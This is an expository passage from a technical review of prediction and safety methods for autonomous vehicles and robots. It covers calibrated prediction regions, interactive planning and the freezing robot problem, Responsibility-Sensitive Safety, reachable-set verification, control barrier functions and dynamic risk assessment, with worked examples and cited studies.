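A car must avoid the cyclist at every moment, so a single radius for the cyclist's position three seconds ahead is not enough. Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted miss rate evenly over the future steps. With 20 steps, each gets 0.25 percent, and the chance of a miss at any of them stays within 5 percent. This requires more data, because the rank of the error used as the radius cannot exceed *k*, the number of recorded errors. (*k* + 1) × 0.0025 must therefore be at least 1, so the developer needs at least 399 cases. With exactly 399, the radius at each step is the largest recorded error, so one unusual recording can determine it.

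Road safety demands miss rates far below 5 percent. By the same formula, a developer would need at least 999,999 cases to reach a miss rate of one in a million at a single step. A miss does not always cause a collision, since the cyclist may have moved away from the car. But the 5 percent is an average over all cases, so if one scene in 50 contains a child who runs into the road, the region could miss every such child and still meet its target.

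The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the new and recorded cases would not change their joint probability. Bad weather or a different city can break this assumption, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes regions that remain valid under such changes. The car's own behaviour can break it too. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions do not change how pedestrians behave, which they consider approximately true if the car drives conservatively. But even cautious driving can change what others do. For example, a cyclist may go because the car slows.

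### When the plan changes the behaviour it predicts

The planner uses the safety radius to choose the car's path, and people respond to that path. Their responses change the prediction errors and therefore the radius the planner should have used. If the developer records new data and recalculates the radius, the car drives differently again, so the new data are also out of date.

One possible repair is to go round this circle until it settles. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) let simulated vehicles interact, calculate the radius, give the vehicles the new radius and record again. In the version that worked best, they also retrained the prediction model in each round. They compared this with calibrating once on the same total amount of data:

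| Test | Calibration | Permitted misses | Actual misses | Collisions | Reached goal without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | Once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles | Repeated, with retraining | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three vehicles | Once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles | Repeated, with retraining | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

With two vehicles, calibrating once made the radius far too large, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three, it made the radius far too small, so a developer could not have known in advance whether to increase or reduce it. Binny and Dixit prove that repeated calibration settles if each change in the radius leads to a smaller change in the next round. That condition can fail. When they ran a version without retraining on three vehicles, the radius seemed stable but began to change again in a longer run.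 The safety guarantee also applies only once the process has settled, so the early rounds should be run in a simulator.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for safety in every round. They start with a radius large enough for any behaviour and reduce it gradually. Each new radius is the one that the latest data support, plus an allowance for how much people might change their behaviour in response to the new plan. In one simulation, a drone among five others started with a radius of 8 metres, and the first recordings supported 1.31 metres. The allowance was 0.6 metres for every metre of change in the radius, so the next radius was 3.82 metres:

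1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − 3.82) = 3.82

After five rounds the radius was about 1 metre. In a second simulation, a car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, and the researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the prediction model. The predicted region was supposed to contain the pedestrian's path 90 percent of the time. The new method achieved this, but with one-time calibration, coverage fell almost to zero. The pedestrian left the region by stepping away from the car, so the low coverage does not mean that nearly every run ended in a collision.

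The method requires a known limit on how strongly people's movements respond to a change of plan. The researchers can calculate this limit for a simulated pedestrian whose equations they wrote, but no one has an equation for a real one. They suggest estimating the limit from data, but the guarantee would then be only as good as the estimate. The drone simulation was also a mild test, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, and so every method avoided all collisions.

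### Why a cautious robot can freeze

Larger safety regions leave less room to move. In a crowd, they can cause what Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path ahead as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves.

Trautman and Krause showed that more accurate predictions for each person would not stop robots from getting stuck in crowds. Uncertainty can make the regions around people grow until they block every route, but a robot can also get stuck when it knows everyone's path exactly. Suppose two people walk towards a robot side by side with 1 metre between them, and the robot needs 1.5 metres to pass safely. The people would each step aside by 25 centimetres, but the robot's planner treats their paths as fixed, so it finds no way through. In one of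 Trautman's trials in a university cafeteria, a robot whose planner did not account for cooperation ran into a wall while trying to keep out of people's way, although people in the same room were passing between one another.

*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) reports that robots in nearly every study before 2010 first predicted what people would do and then acted. Trautman's alternative combines the two steps. The software starts with a range of possible paths for each person and the robot. It then lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close, so combinations in which everyone gives way a little become more likely. The robot follows its own path from a likely combination.

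*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2013) reports a test of this method over 488 runs in the cafeteria. At nearly one person per square metre, the robot performed about as well as one that a human steered by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A reactive planner, which responded only to people's present positions, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. This is strong evidence for modelling cooperation, though overhead cameras tracked the people, so the robot did not have to rely on its own sensors. Wrongly expecting someone to step aside is also less dangerous at a robot's walking pace than at the speed of a car.

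Later work tried other remedies. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies both excessive uncertainty and the lack of a model of cooperation as causes of freezing. *L2B* (2020) describes a robot that can address nearby people to clear a path. In *Frozone* (2020), a robot identifies areas where it would be likely to freeze and steers around them. This reduces freezing but, as the paper acknowledges, cannot eliminate it without human cooperation.

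Game theory offers a more explicit account of how each side's choice depends on the other's, and Rahmani and colleagues list it among the main techniques for modelling traffic. Suppose a car and a cyclist meet at a junction, and the costs of each outcome in lost seconds are as follows, with a collision counted as 1,000:

| | Cyclist yields | Cyclist rides on |
|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | Each loses 5 | Car loses 3, cyclist loses 0 |
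| **Car drives on** | Car loses 0, cyclist loses 3 | Each loses 1,000 |

There are two stable outcomes. In each, one party goes and the other yields, and neither would gain by changing its choice alone. The losses each party faces do not determine which outcome will occur, so road users need a priority rule or a signal. If the car cannot tell what the cyclist will do, it should drive on only when the chance that the cyclist rides on is below about 0.5 percent, the point at which driving on and yielding have the same expected loss. An error of one percentage point in the prediction can therefore lead the car to make the wrong choice.

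A planner can also assume that the car moves first and the cyclist responds. If the car is clearly driving on, the cyclist's best response is to yield, so the planner will choose to drive on. This keeps traffic efficient if the cyclist has seen the car and reasons the same way, but it can be deadly if the cyclist is looking at a phone. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write that, in planning generally, methods that model interaction perform better in practice but have lacked safety guarantees, while methods that obtain guarantees from worst-case assumptions tend to be too cautious.

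### Whether accurate predictions make for safer driving

If interaction matters this much, a model's accuracy on recorded traffic may poorly predict how well a car drives when using it. Comparing outputs with a recording is called open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the car acts on its predictions, and its actions change what happens next.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared prediction accuracy with driving performance, a combined measure of safety, speed and comfort. It paired ten prediction models, ranging from constant velocity to large neural networks, with two planners in a simulator where other road users reacted to the car. Driving performance correlated strongly with accuracy measured during the simulated drives, but not with accuracy on recorded data. The two accuracies differ because the prediction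 model affects how the car drives, which affects how the agents around it behave. Computation time also mattered, since a slow model leaves the planner working with old information.

The planner can matter more than the prediction model. Bouzidi and colleagues ran their 50 interactive scenes with two planners. One used only the most probable trajectory of each road user. The other made a plan for each of several trajectories and started all the plans the same way, so that it could delay choosing between them. The table gives the number of scenes with a collision, converted from the published percentages. "Mini" marks a smaller version of a model.

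| Prediction model | minADE<sub>6</sub> during the drives | Collisions, one trajectory | Collisions, several trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded future | 0 m | 6 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 7 | 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 5 | 2 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 6 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 8 | 1 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 7 | 4 |
| Simple extrapolation | 1.52 to 2.93 m | 9 | 2 |

Even with perfect knowledge of the future, the simpler planner collided in six scenes. Switching to the other planner reduced collisions for every prediction model, whereas using a more accurate model did not consistently help. Individual models differed by only a few scenes, which could be due to chance. Bouzidi and colleagues also found that the simpler planner drove badly with models whose predictions jumped from one moment to the next, a fault that ADE and FDE do not measure. The other road users in this experiment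 repeated their recorded movements and could not respond to the car, so the experiment tests how prediction and planning work together but not the effect that Tran and colleagues studied.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for complete driving systems tested both ways, to see whether better open-loop scores predict better closed-loop results. The closed-loop test, Bench2Drive, has 220 short simulated routes with traffic that reacts to the vehicle. The best of these systems scored about 89 out of 100 and completed about 71 percent of the routes without an infraction.

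Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path had no significant correlation with the driving score. Wang and colleagues give the rank correlation as −0.36, where −1 would mean that systems with closer paths always drove better. The seven pairs of results they list give a figure closer to −0.14, an even weaker correlation. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, checks a planned four-second path for collisions, departures from the road and progress. Its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight systems.

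That figure offers limited reassurance about safety. The part of the NAVSIM score that measures progress correlated at 0.83 with the driving score, but the part that measures collisions correlated at only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision results but came only fifth of the eight systems, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Bench2Drive's penalty for slow driving. The eight systems were also within two percentage points of one another on NAVSIM's collision measure, which leaves little variation to correlate with the driving score. The study therefore shows that an open-loop test can predict a combined driving score, but not that it can predict how often a system crashes.

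Combined scores can also hide differences between systems in closed-loop tests. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway roadworks, compared two systems whose driving scores differed by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. One drove more aggressively and completed more of its routes, while the other committed fewer infractions. An open-loop test could not have shown this trade-off because the recording fixes how far the car travels.

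Some evidence also favours open-loop accuracy. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report on Waymo's research, found that open-loop errors and closed-loop failures both fell steadily as models of one design were trained with more computing power. The report notes that studies with negative results had compared models of different designs. A developer who enlarges an existing model may therefore learn something useful from its open-loop error, but the error is much less informative for choosing between designs. The relationship may not last even within one approach. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that open-loop error kept falling as developers added training data, but closed-loop driving did not improve indefinitely.

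## Safe distances and reachable sets

Even a prediction model that is nearly always right can miss the rare driver who brakes hard. Some safety methods therefore require the car to stay safe whatever other road users do within limits that engineers assume, such as how hard a driver might brake, rather than relying on what those road users will probably do.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

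*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the company Mobileye, presents a well-known set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS requires that a car never cause a collision and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not require that a car never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a busy highway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm someone.

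RSS turns this duty into five rules. A car must not hit the vehicle in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid any accident it can without causing another. At the junction, the car would have to brake even if the cyclist failed to give way, as long as braking would not cause another accident.

The first rule leads to a formula for the following distance, with these symbols:

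| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>r</sub> | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *v*<sub>f</sub> | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Highest acceleration of the rear car during its response time | 3 m/s² |
| *b*<sub>min</sub> | Weakest braking the rear car will apply after that | 4 m/s² |
| *b*<sub>max</sub> | Hardest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² |

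Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the limits allow. It travels *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>) before it stops. The rear car does not brake until its response time is over, and in the worst case it is speeding up until then. During that time it covers *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ*a*. It then needs at most (*v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) to stop. The gap must make up the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

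*d* = max(0, *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>))

Comparing the cars' stopping positions is enough because *b*<sub>min</sub> is smaller than *b*<sub>max</sub>. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower than the rear car, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

In the example, the rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres, so the rear car must keep a distance of about 43 metres. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

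| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 63 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m |

Raising *b*<sub>min</sub> from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the required gap. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly that gap, lane capacity rises from about 1,500 to 2,500 cars an hour. But the car must then brake at 6 m/s² or harder whenever it has come too close and its response time has passed. Such hard braking is uncomfortable for passengers and gives the following vehicle less time to react.

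A car that keeps a safe distance also needs a rule for when the gap becomes too small, for instance because the front car has begun to brake. In RSS, this rule is the proper response. During its response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. After that it must brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not start while the gap is unsafe.

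Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front. The car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, uses a theorem prover, software that checks proofs, to confirm that RSS prevents collisions along the lane. It then derives driving code from the model in a way that preserves the proof.

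The calculation is also fast, since a car can work out its response to each nearby vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works only because the rules never require opposite responses. If a front car also had to speed up when another car approached from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once.

### Who chooses the limits

The rear car cannot know how good the front car's brakes are. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² when the assumed limit was 8 m/s², it stops 5 metres sooner. In the worst case the formula allows for, the rear car then hits it at about 6 metres per second (23 km/h). A higher limit would prevent this, but at the extreme it would make the car treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They argue that regulation should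 set the values, since these determine what each driver may assume about the others.

IEEE, an association of engineers, published the standard IEEE 2846 in 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must take into account. A companion guide, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), describes how developers can find values for these assumptions and check them. Developers therefore make much of the choice themselves and have to defend it in the safety case. IEEE's working group on behavioral safety states that the standard does not cover errors of perception or prediction and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

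The choice of model can also affect who is blamed. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers replay a simulated conflict with a reference driver in place of the tested car to see how that driver would have responded. They use RSS as one of three references but rely mainly on another, which brakes gradually harder as the danger increases. They consider this closer to how drivers brake than a switch between "safe" and "unsafe".

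### Calculating where others could be

A following distance covers one kind of encounter. For streets of any layout, engineers can calculate each agent's reachable set, which contains every state the agent could be in at a given time. Suppose the cyclist, who is 15 metres from the junction and riding at 5 metres per second, can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared and brake at up to 2.5. After one second, the cyclist will have covered between 3.75 and 5.5 metres. After three seconds, the range runs from 5 metres, if the cyclist has stopped, to 19.5. The car reaches the junction after three seconds, when the cyclist could also be there, so a collision is possible if the car drives on.

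Reachable sets that include every physically possible motion of other vehicles soon cover the whole road. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, points out that a car using such sets could never pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, because that vehicle might always swerve across. The alternative is to remove motions that traffic rules forbid from the sets. Koschi calls the resulting goal legal safety, under which the car must avoid a collision whatever others do within the rules.

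The software starts with all the positions and speeds an agent might have now, given sensor error. It projects this set forward in time with a simple model that limits only speed and acceleration, and enlarges it by the agent's size. Then it removes the parts the agent could reach only illegally. Vehicles may not reverse, leave the road, move into a lane for oncoming traffic or exceed the speed limit by more than a chosen factor, and they must keep a safe distance when they follow the car. Pedestrians may enter the road only at crossings, except that those already walking towards the road may cross it and those walking along it may step onto a strip at the edge.

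The simple model makes the calculation faster and still covers everything a real vehicle could do, because it allows more movement than real vehicles are capable of. A traffic rule that the engineers forget to program likewise makes the car more cautious, because the software only excludes behaviour from its predictions of other vehicles if a programmed rule forbids it.

With the car's own options, by contrast, the danger is overestimation, because the software may then count on an escape that does not exist. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, Koschi and colleagues calculated that no evasive manoeuvre could exist if the car waited longer than 0.8 seconds. Showing that the car can still escape requires constructing a manoeuvre, and the latest one they could construct began after 0.7 seconds.

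### Accepting a plan only if an escape remains

Earlier work by Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already tested reachable sets on an automated car. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, built a safety layer that can check the plans of any driving software. It works in repeated cycles:

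1. The driving software proposes a plan for the next few seconds.
2. The safety layer calculates where others could legally be during that time.
3. It checks that the first short part of the plan stays clear of those areas.
4. It searches for a fail-safe manoeuvre that continues from there and brings the car to rest in a suitable place, for example outside the junction.
5. If it finds one in time, the car drives the first part of the new plan. Otherwise the car continues with the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe manoeuvre if necessary.

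The car therefore always has a checked way to stop, whatever happens to later proposals. As with RSS, the proof is by induction and uses the safety of each cycle to show that the next is safe.

At the junction, the car can delay its decision for two seconds, until it is 10 metres away. Suppose the cyclist has by then been braking for one second and is riding at 2.5 metres per second, with 6.25 metres to go. Even if the cyclist accelerated again, they would need 1.8 seconds to reach the crossing point. The car needs about 1.7 seconds to clear it, allowing for the car's length and the width of the cyclist's path, so it may go. If the cyclist has not slowed down, the car must stop. The car has to treat the cyclist as a threat only while the calculation shows that a collision is possible.

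Pek and colleagues tested the method offline on traffic they had recorded with a BMW. One recording showed a left turn across the path of a cyclist and oncoming cars, and another showed a pedestrian crossing the road while looking at a phone. Computation took 177 milliseconds on average, and new plans arrived every 600 milliseconds. They combined the safety layer with three driving programs, one of which ignored all other road users. Koschi reports that even that program drove without a collision. At the junction it braked at up to 6 metres per second squared and waited for less than two seconds.

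In a related study, *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a real BMW and either foam dummies or simulated vehicles. In some experiments, a program proposed random speeds and swerves. The fail-safe manoeuvres kept the car safe in every experiment, either by braking or by steering into another lane or onto the shoulder. On average, predicting where other road users could be took 20.1 milliseconds, and planning the manoeuvre took 16.1 milliseconds.

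To find out how often the method would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. They then checked the driver's actions as though software had proposed them. On the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed. The other 101 fall into these groups:

| Cause | Failed checks | Was the situation unsafe? |
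|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Priority rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
| Failure of the planning calculation | 14 | No |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | No |

The 54 false alarms would amount to about 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive, which is the average length. The longest would have slowed the car by 30 percent. This is good evidence that the method need not bring a car to a standstill in normal traffic. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the safety layer never controlled the car on these drives and other drivers could not respond to its interventions.

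### Being at rest before a collision

A robot in a hospital corridor has no traffic rules to rely on. A common goal for such robots is passive safety, which requires the robot to be at rest before any collision. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) calculate the distance at which a robot must brake by adding how far it travels while braking, how far an approaching obstacle could travel in that time, and a buffer. Suppose the robot takes 1 second and 1 metre to stop, people walk at up to 2 metres per second, and the buffer is 0.5 metres. The robot must then start braking when a person is 3.5 metres away.

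A person may run, however, and exceed the maximum speed the robot's designers assumed. Aniculaesei and colleagues therefore add a monitor that stops the robot when it observes anything moving faster than that limit. The robot may still stop too late if the runner is already close.

A robot can also be passively safe and still cause an injury. If it stops 1 metre in front of a cyclist who needs 5 metres to brake, it is at rest when the cyclist hits it. The stronger form, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid the collision. Koschi considers plain passive safety of limited use on roads for this reason. Even a car that leaves everyone enough room when it stops may be in danger afterwards, for example if it has stopped in a motorway lane.

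### Control barrier functions

Another method builds the safety limit directly into the controller, which turns plans into steering and braking. It uses a control barrier function, *h*, which measures how far the system is from danger. The function is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. At every moment, the controller may choose only actions that satisfy the following inequality, in which γ is a positive constant:

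d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. Suppose *h* is the gap to the car in front minus the RSS distance, and γ is 0.5 per second. A margin of 10 metres may then shrink by at most 5 metres per second, a margin of 2 metres by at most 1 metre per second, and a margin of zero not at all. A system that starts in the safe region therefore stays there, which engineers call forward invariance.

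The guarantee requires that there is always a permitted action that satisfies the inequality. If *h* were only the gap, a car travelling at 20 metres per second could be 5 metres behind a stationary truck with *h* still positive, although no brakes could stop it in time. The function therefore has to account for braking distance. The rate of change of *h* also depends on what the other driver does, so the controller needs the same kind of assumption about that driver as RSS does.

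### What can break the guarantees

All these proofs depend on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly. If the rear car in the RSS example measures the front car's speed as 20 metres per second when it is 18, the calculated distance is almost 5 metres too short. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view. An engineer can add a margin for a known measurement error, but not for an object that the sensors miss.

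In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, John McDermid of the University of York warned that the safety layer would probably use the same sensors as the driving software, so one error could affect both. He also mentioned wrong classifications, as in the Tempe crash. Pek and colleagues' software partly addresses wrong classifications because it can calculate the reachable sets for every type of road user that an uncertain object might be. In Tempe, a set for a pedestrian walking towards the car's lane would have included the path the woman took.

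The second assumption is that others stay within the limits. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because road users may not follow the common-sense rules it attributes to them, but the same objection applies to legal safety. If the software removes all illegal behaviour from the cyclist's reachable set, including failure to give way, the set ends at the edge of the junction. The car may then drive on, and the guarantee fails if the cyclist does not give way, which is the case that makes the junction dangerous. Ron Chrisley, of the University of Sussex, told the Science Media Centre that it would be little comfort to a victim's family to learn that the car had not strictly caused a collision it could have avoided.

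Pek and colleagues reply that when their software detects a violation, it immediately adds the illegal behaviour to its prediction and searches for a new fail-safe manoeuvre, though by then there may be none. Operators can also relax the rules in advance, for example near a school. The researchers did this for the pedestrian with the phone, so the car was ready to stop. Noel Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, objected that a car's sensors could not tell that somebody was looking at a phone. The test therefore shows that the method works once somebody has chosen suitable limits, but not whether a car could choose them itself.

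Wider limits protect against more behaviour, but they can bring back the freezing robot problem. Benjamin Heydecker, of University College London, expected the method to produce low speeds and stop-go driving. McDermid noted that in the junction test the car would spend more than half its time on fail-safe manoeuvres, which could annoy or even endanger other road users. Althoff said in *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a report from TUM, where the researchers worked, that the simulations showed no loss of driving performance. The test drives near Munich support him more than the junction test does, though the car spent part of its time at the junction letting a cyclist pass, as a careful human would have.

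### Faster calculations and limits learned on the road

Computing time still limits how precise the sets can be. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) states that exact calculations are too slow for complex traffic and that faster, simplified ones tend to overestimate risk. The planner in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) uses intervals, which store only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. This makes it fast enough to calculate a reachable set for every plan it samples while the system is moving.

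Engineers can also use reachable sets to check decisions from software that they cannot verify directly. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model proposes a ranked list of driving actions, such as following the car ahead. The system checks the actions in order until it verifies one as safe, and keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre ready in parallel.

Other researchers try to reduce excessive caution by learning each driver's limits as the car drives. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the car starts with a narrow range for another driver's acceleration and widens it whenever the driver's acceleration falls outside it. The car then calculates the reachable set from this range and uses barrier functions to keep a backup plan clear of that set. The main plan and the backup share their first steps, so the car can switch between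 them.

The researchers tested this on a recorded highway scene in which a vehicle changes lanes in stages, pauses and then cuts in front of the car. They varied the starting distance and ran each method 33 times:

| Assumption about other drivers | Runs with a collision | Smallest distance to another vehicle | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow a single predicted path | 27% | 0.3 m | 19.9 m/s |
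| They may accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 6.5 m | 15.8 m/s |
| They stay within the learned range | 0% | 1.5 m | 19.3 m/s |

With learned limits, the car avoided every collision and drove almost as fast as the version that relied on a single prediction. Each plan took 34 milliseconds to calculate. When the researchers greatly increased the sensor noise, the car still had no collisions but slowed to about 16 metres per second.

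The vehicle in this scene gave the car a warning, however, because its first lane change widened the range before it cut in. A driver who cruises steadily and then brakes hard would give no such warning. In the test, the range began at only 0.2 metres per second squared along the road, which Yang and colleagues describe as a deliberate underestimate. They note that the method covers the worst case if the initial range includes it. But because the range never shrinks, learning would then not make the car any less cautious.

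## Assessing risk during operation and falling back

A reachable set includes everything an agent could do, without distinguishing likely movements from unlikely ones. To compare its own options, a vehicle needs to estimate how dangerous each one is. In the dynamic risk assessment Wardziński proposed, the vehicle weighs the agent's possible movements by their probability and consequences.

### The risk of an action

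The risk *R* of an action *a* is a sum over everything that nearby agents might do:

*R*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*b* | *a*) × *P*(collision | *a*, *b*) × *S*(*a*, *b*)

Here *b* is one possible behaviour and *S* is the severity of the collision that would follow. The probability of a behaviour depends on *a* because people respond to the car.

Suppose a car travels at 13 metres per second (47 km/h) towards a pedestrian at the kerb. With a probability of 0.02, the pedestrian steps into its path when the car is 15 metres away. The car reacts in 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 6.5 metres before it starts to brake, which leaves 8.5 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at about 8 metres per second:

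√(13² − 2 × 6 × 8.5) ≈ 8.2

If the car has already slowed to 8 metres per second, it stops in about 9 metres and hits nobody.

Suppose that one in five collisions at 8.2 metres per second causes a serious injury. The risk of holding speed is then 0.02 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.004, or one serious injury in 250 such encounters. If the car slows instead, with gentle braking and acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it loses 1.7 seconds, and in 98 percent of cases the delay is unnecessary. A driver behind may also run into it. If that happens once in 10,000 times and one such crash in 50 causes a serious injury, slowing carries a risk of 0.000002. Holding speed is therefore 2,000 times as likely to cause a serious injury, and slowing adds about seven minutes of delay in total for each serious injury avoided.

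If a pedestrian's chance of stepping out is only 1 in 100,000, the two risks are equal, and slowing down gains nothing. The car therefore has to tell these two pedestrians apart, but its estimates can be rough. If it put the first pedestrian's chance at 0.002 instead of 0.02, it would still slow down.

The pedestrian may also step out later, when the car is closer. This changes which speed is best:

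| Car's speed | Pedestrian steps out at 15 m | Pedestrian steps out at 10 m | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m/s | Impact at 8.2 m/s | Impact at 11.3 m/s | None |
| 10.7 m/s | Car just stops | Impact at 7.7 m/s | 0.5 s |
| 8 m/s | Car stops | Car just stops | 1.7 s |

Lower impact speed makes a collision less severe, so the formula also favours braking when it cannot prevent the collision. Uber's software in Tempe did not allow hard braking only to reduce severity. A sum can also combine several dangers, such as a pedestrian appearing on the left and a cyclist on the right. Rasmus Adler of Fraunhofer IESE considers such cases difficult for worst-case methods.

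Multiplying average values can underestimate the risk, however, because the same conditions may affect several factors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that how well a car tracks other vehicles and how badly a collision injures people are statistically dependent, which raises the overall risk. Heavy rain, for instance, can hide a vehicle and lengthen braking distance.

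*ReSonAte* (2021) tested whether a car can estimate such risks while driving. At design time, engineers draw diagrams showing how a threat leads to a hazard and then to an accident, with the barriers in between. The software then updates the probabilities for current conditions. In the CARLA driving simulator, the estimated likelihood of a collision correlated strongly with actual collisions, and the calculation needed little computing power. However, the software did not update accident severity or account for uncertainty about the car's surroundings.

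### Bayesian networks that people can review

The car still needs a source for probabilities such as the 0.02. *SINADRA* (Reich and Trapp, 2020) proposes calculating them with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. Most risk estimates rely on how an agent is already moving, but SINADRA also uses knowledge about what may change the agent's behaviour, so it can raise the estimate before the agent's motion changes.

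A small network for the pedestrian might have two causes, with these invented probabilities:

| Bus arriving across the road? | Pedestrian has seen the car? | Chance of stepping out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.02 |
| No | No | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.001 |

If the perception software estimates an 80 percent chance that a bus is arriving and an independent 50 percent chance that the pedestrian has seen the car, the network weights the four rows accordingly and gives 0.049.

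Engineers build and review the network at design time, and the car only applies it. A reviewer can question each number in the table, which is not possible with the millions of weights in a neural network. But the table doubles in size with each added yes-or-no cause, so ten causes require 1,024 rows. The network also cannot respond to causes its designers left out.

Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) implemented the idea as open-source software in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*. The software identifies the type of situation, predicts other agents' intentions with a Bayesian network, generates their possible trajectories and calculates the risk. They demonstrated it in the CARLA simulator by estimating the risk that a vehicle ahead would brake. The demonstration shows that the steps work together, but a safety case would also need evidence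 that the probabilities match real traffic.

### Relaxing worst-case assumptions

A car that can assess current conditions does not always have to drive as if they were the worst possible. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue that fixed worst-case assumptions would make autonomous systems too expensive to develop. Under dynamic safety management, the system assesses its own safety during operation and adjusts its performance accordingly.

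In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) divide risk assessment during operation into assessing the risk outside the system and assessing what the system can currently do. For the second, they use conditional safety certificates, which list what a machine guarantees under each of several conditions. In their example, a hay baler controls the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, and the two may come from different manufacturers. Experts check each machine's certificate in advance. When a farmer connects the machines, the software compares the tractor's guarantees with the baler's requirements and can set a maximum speed based on the result.

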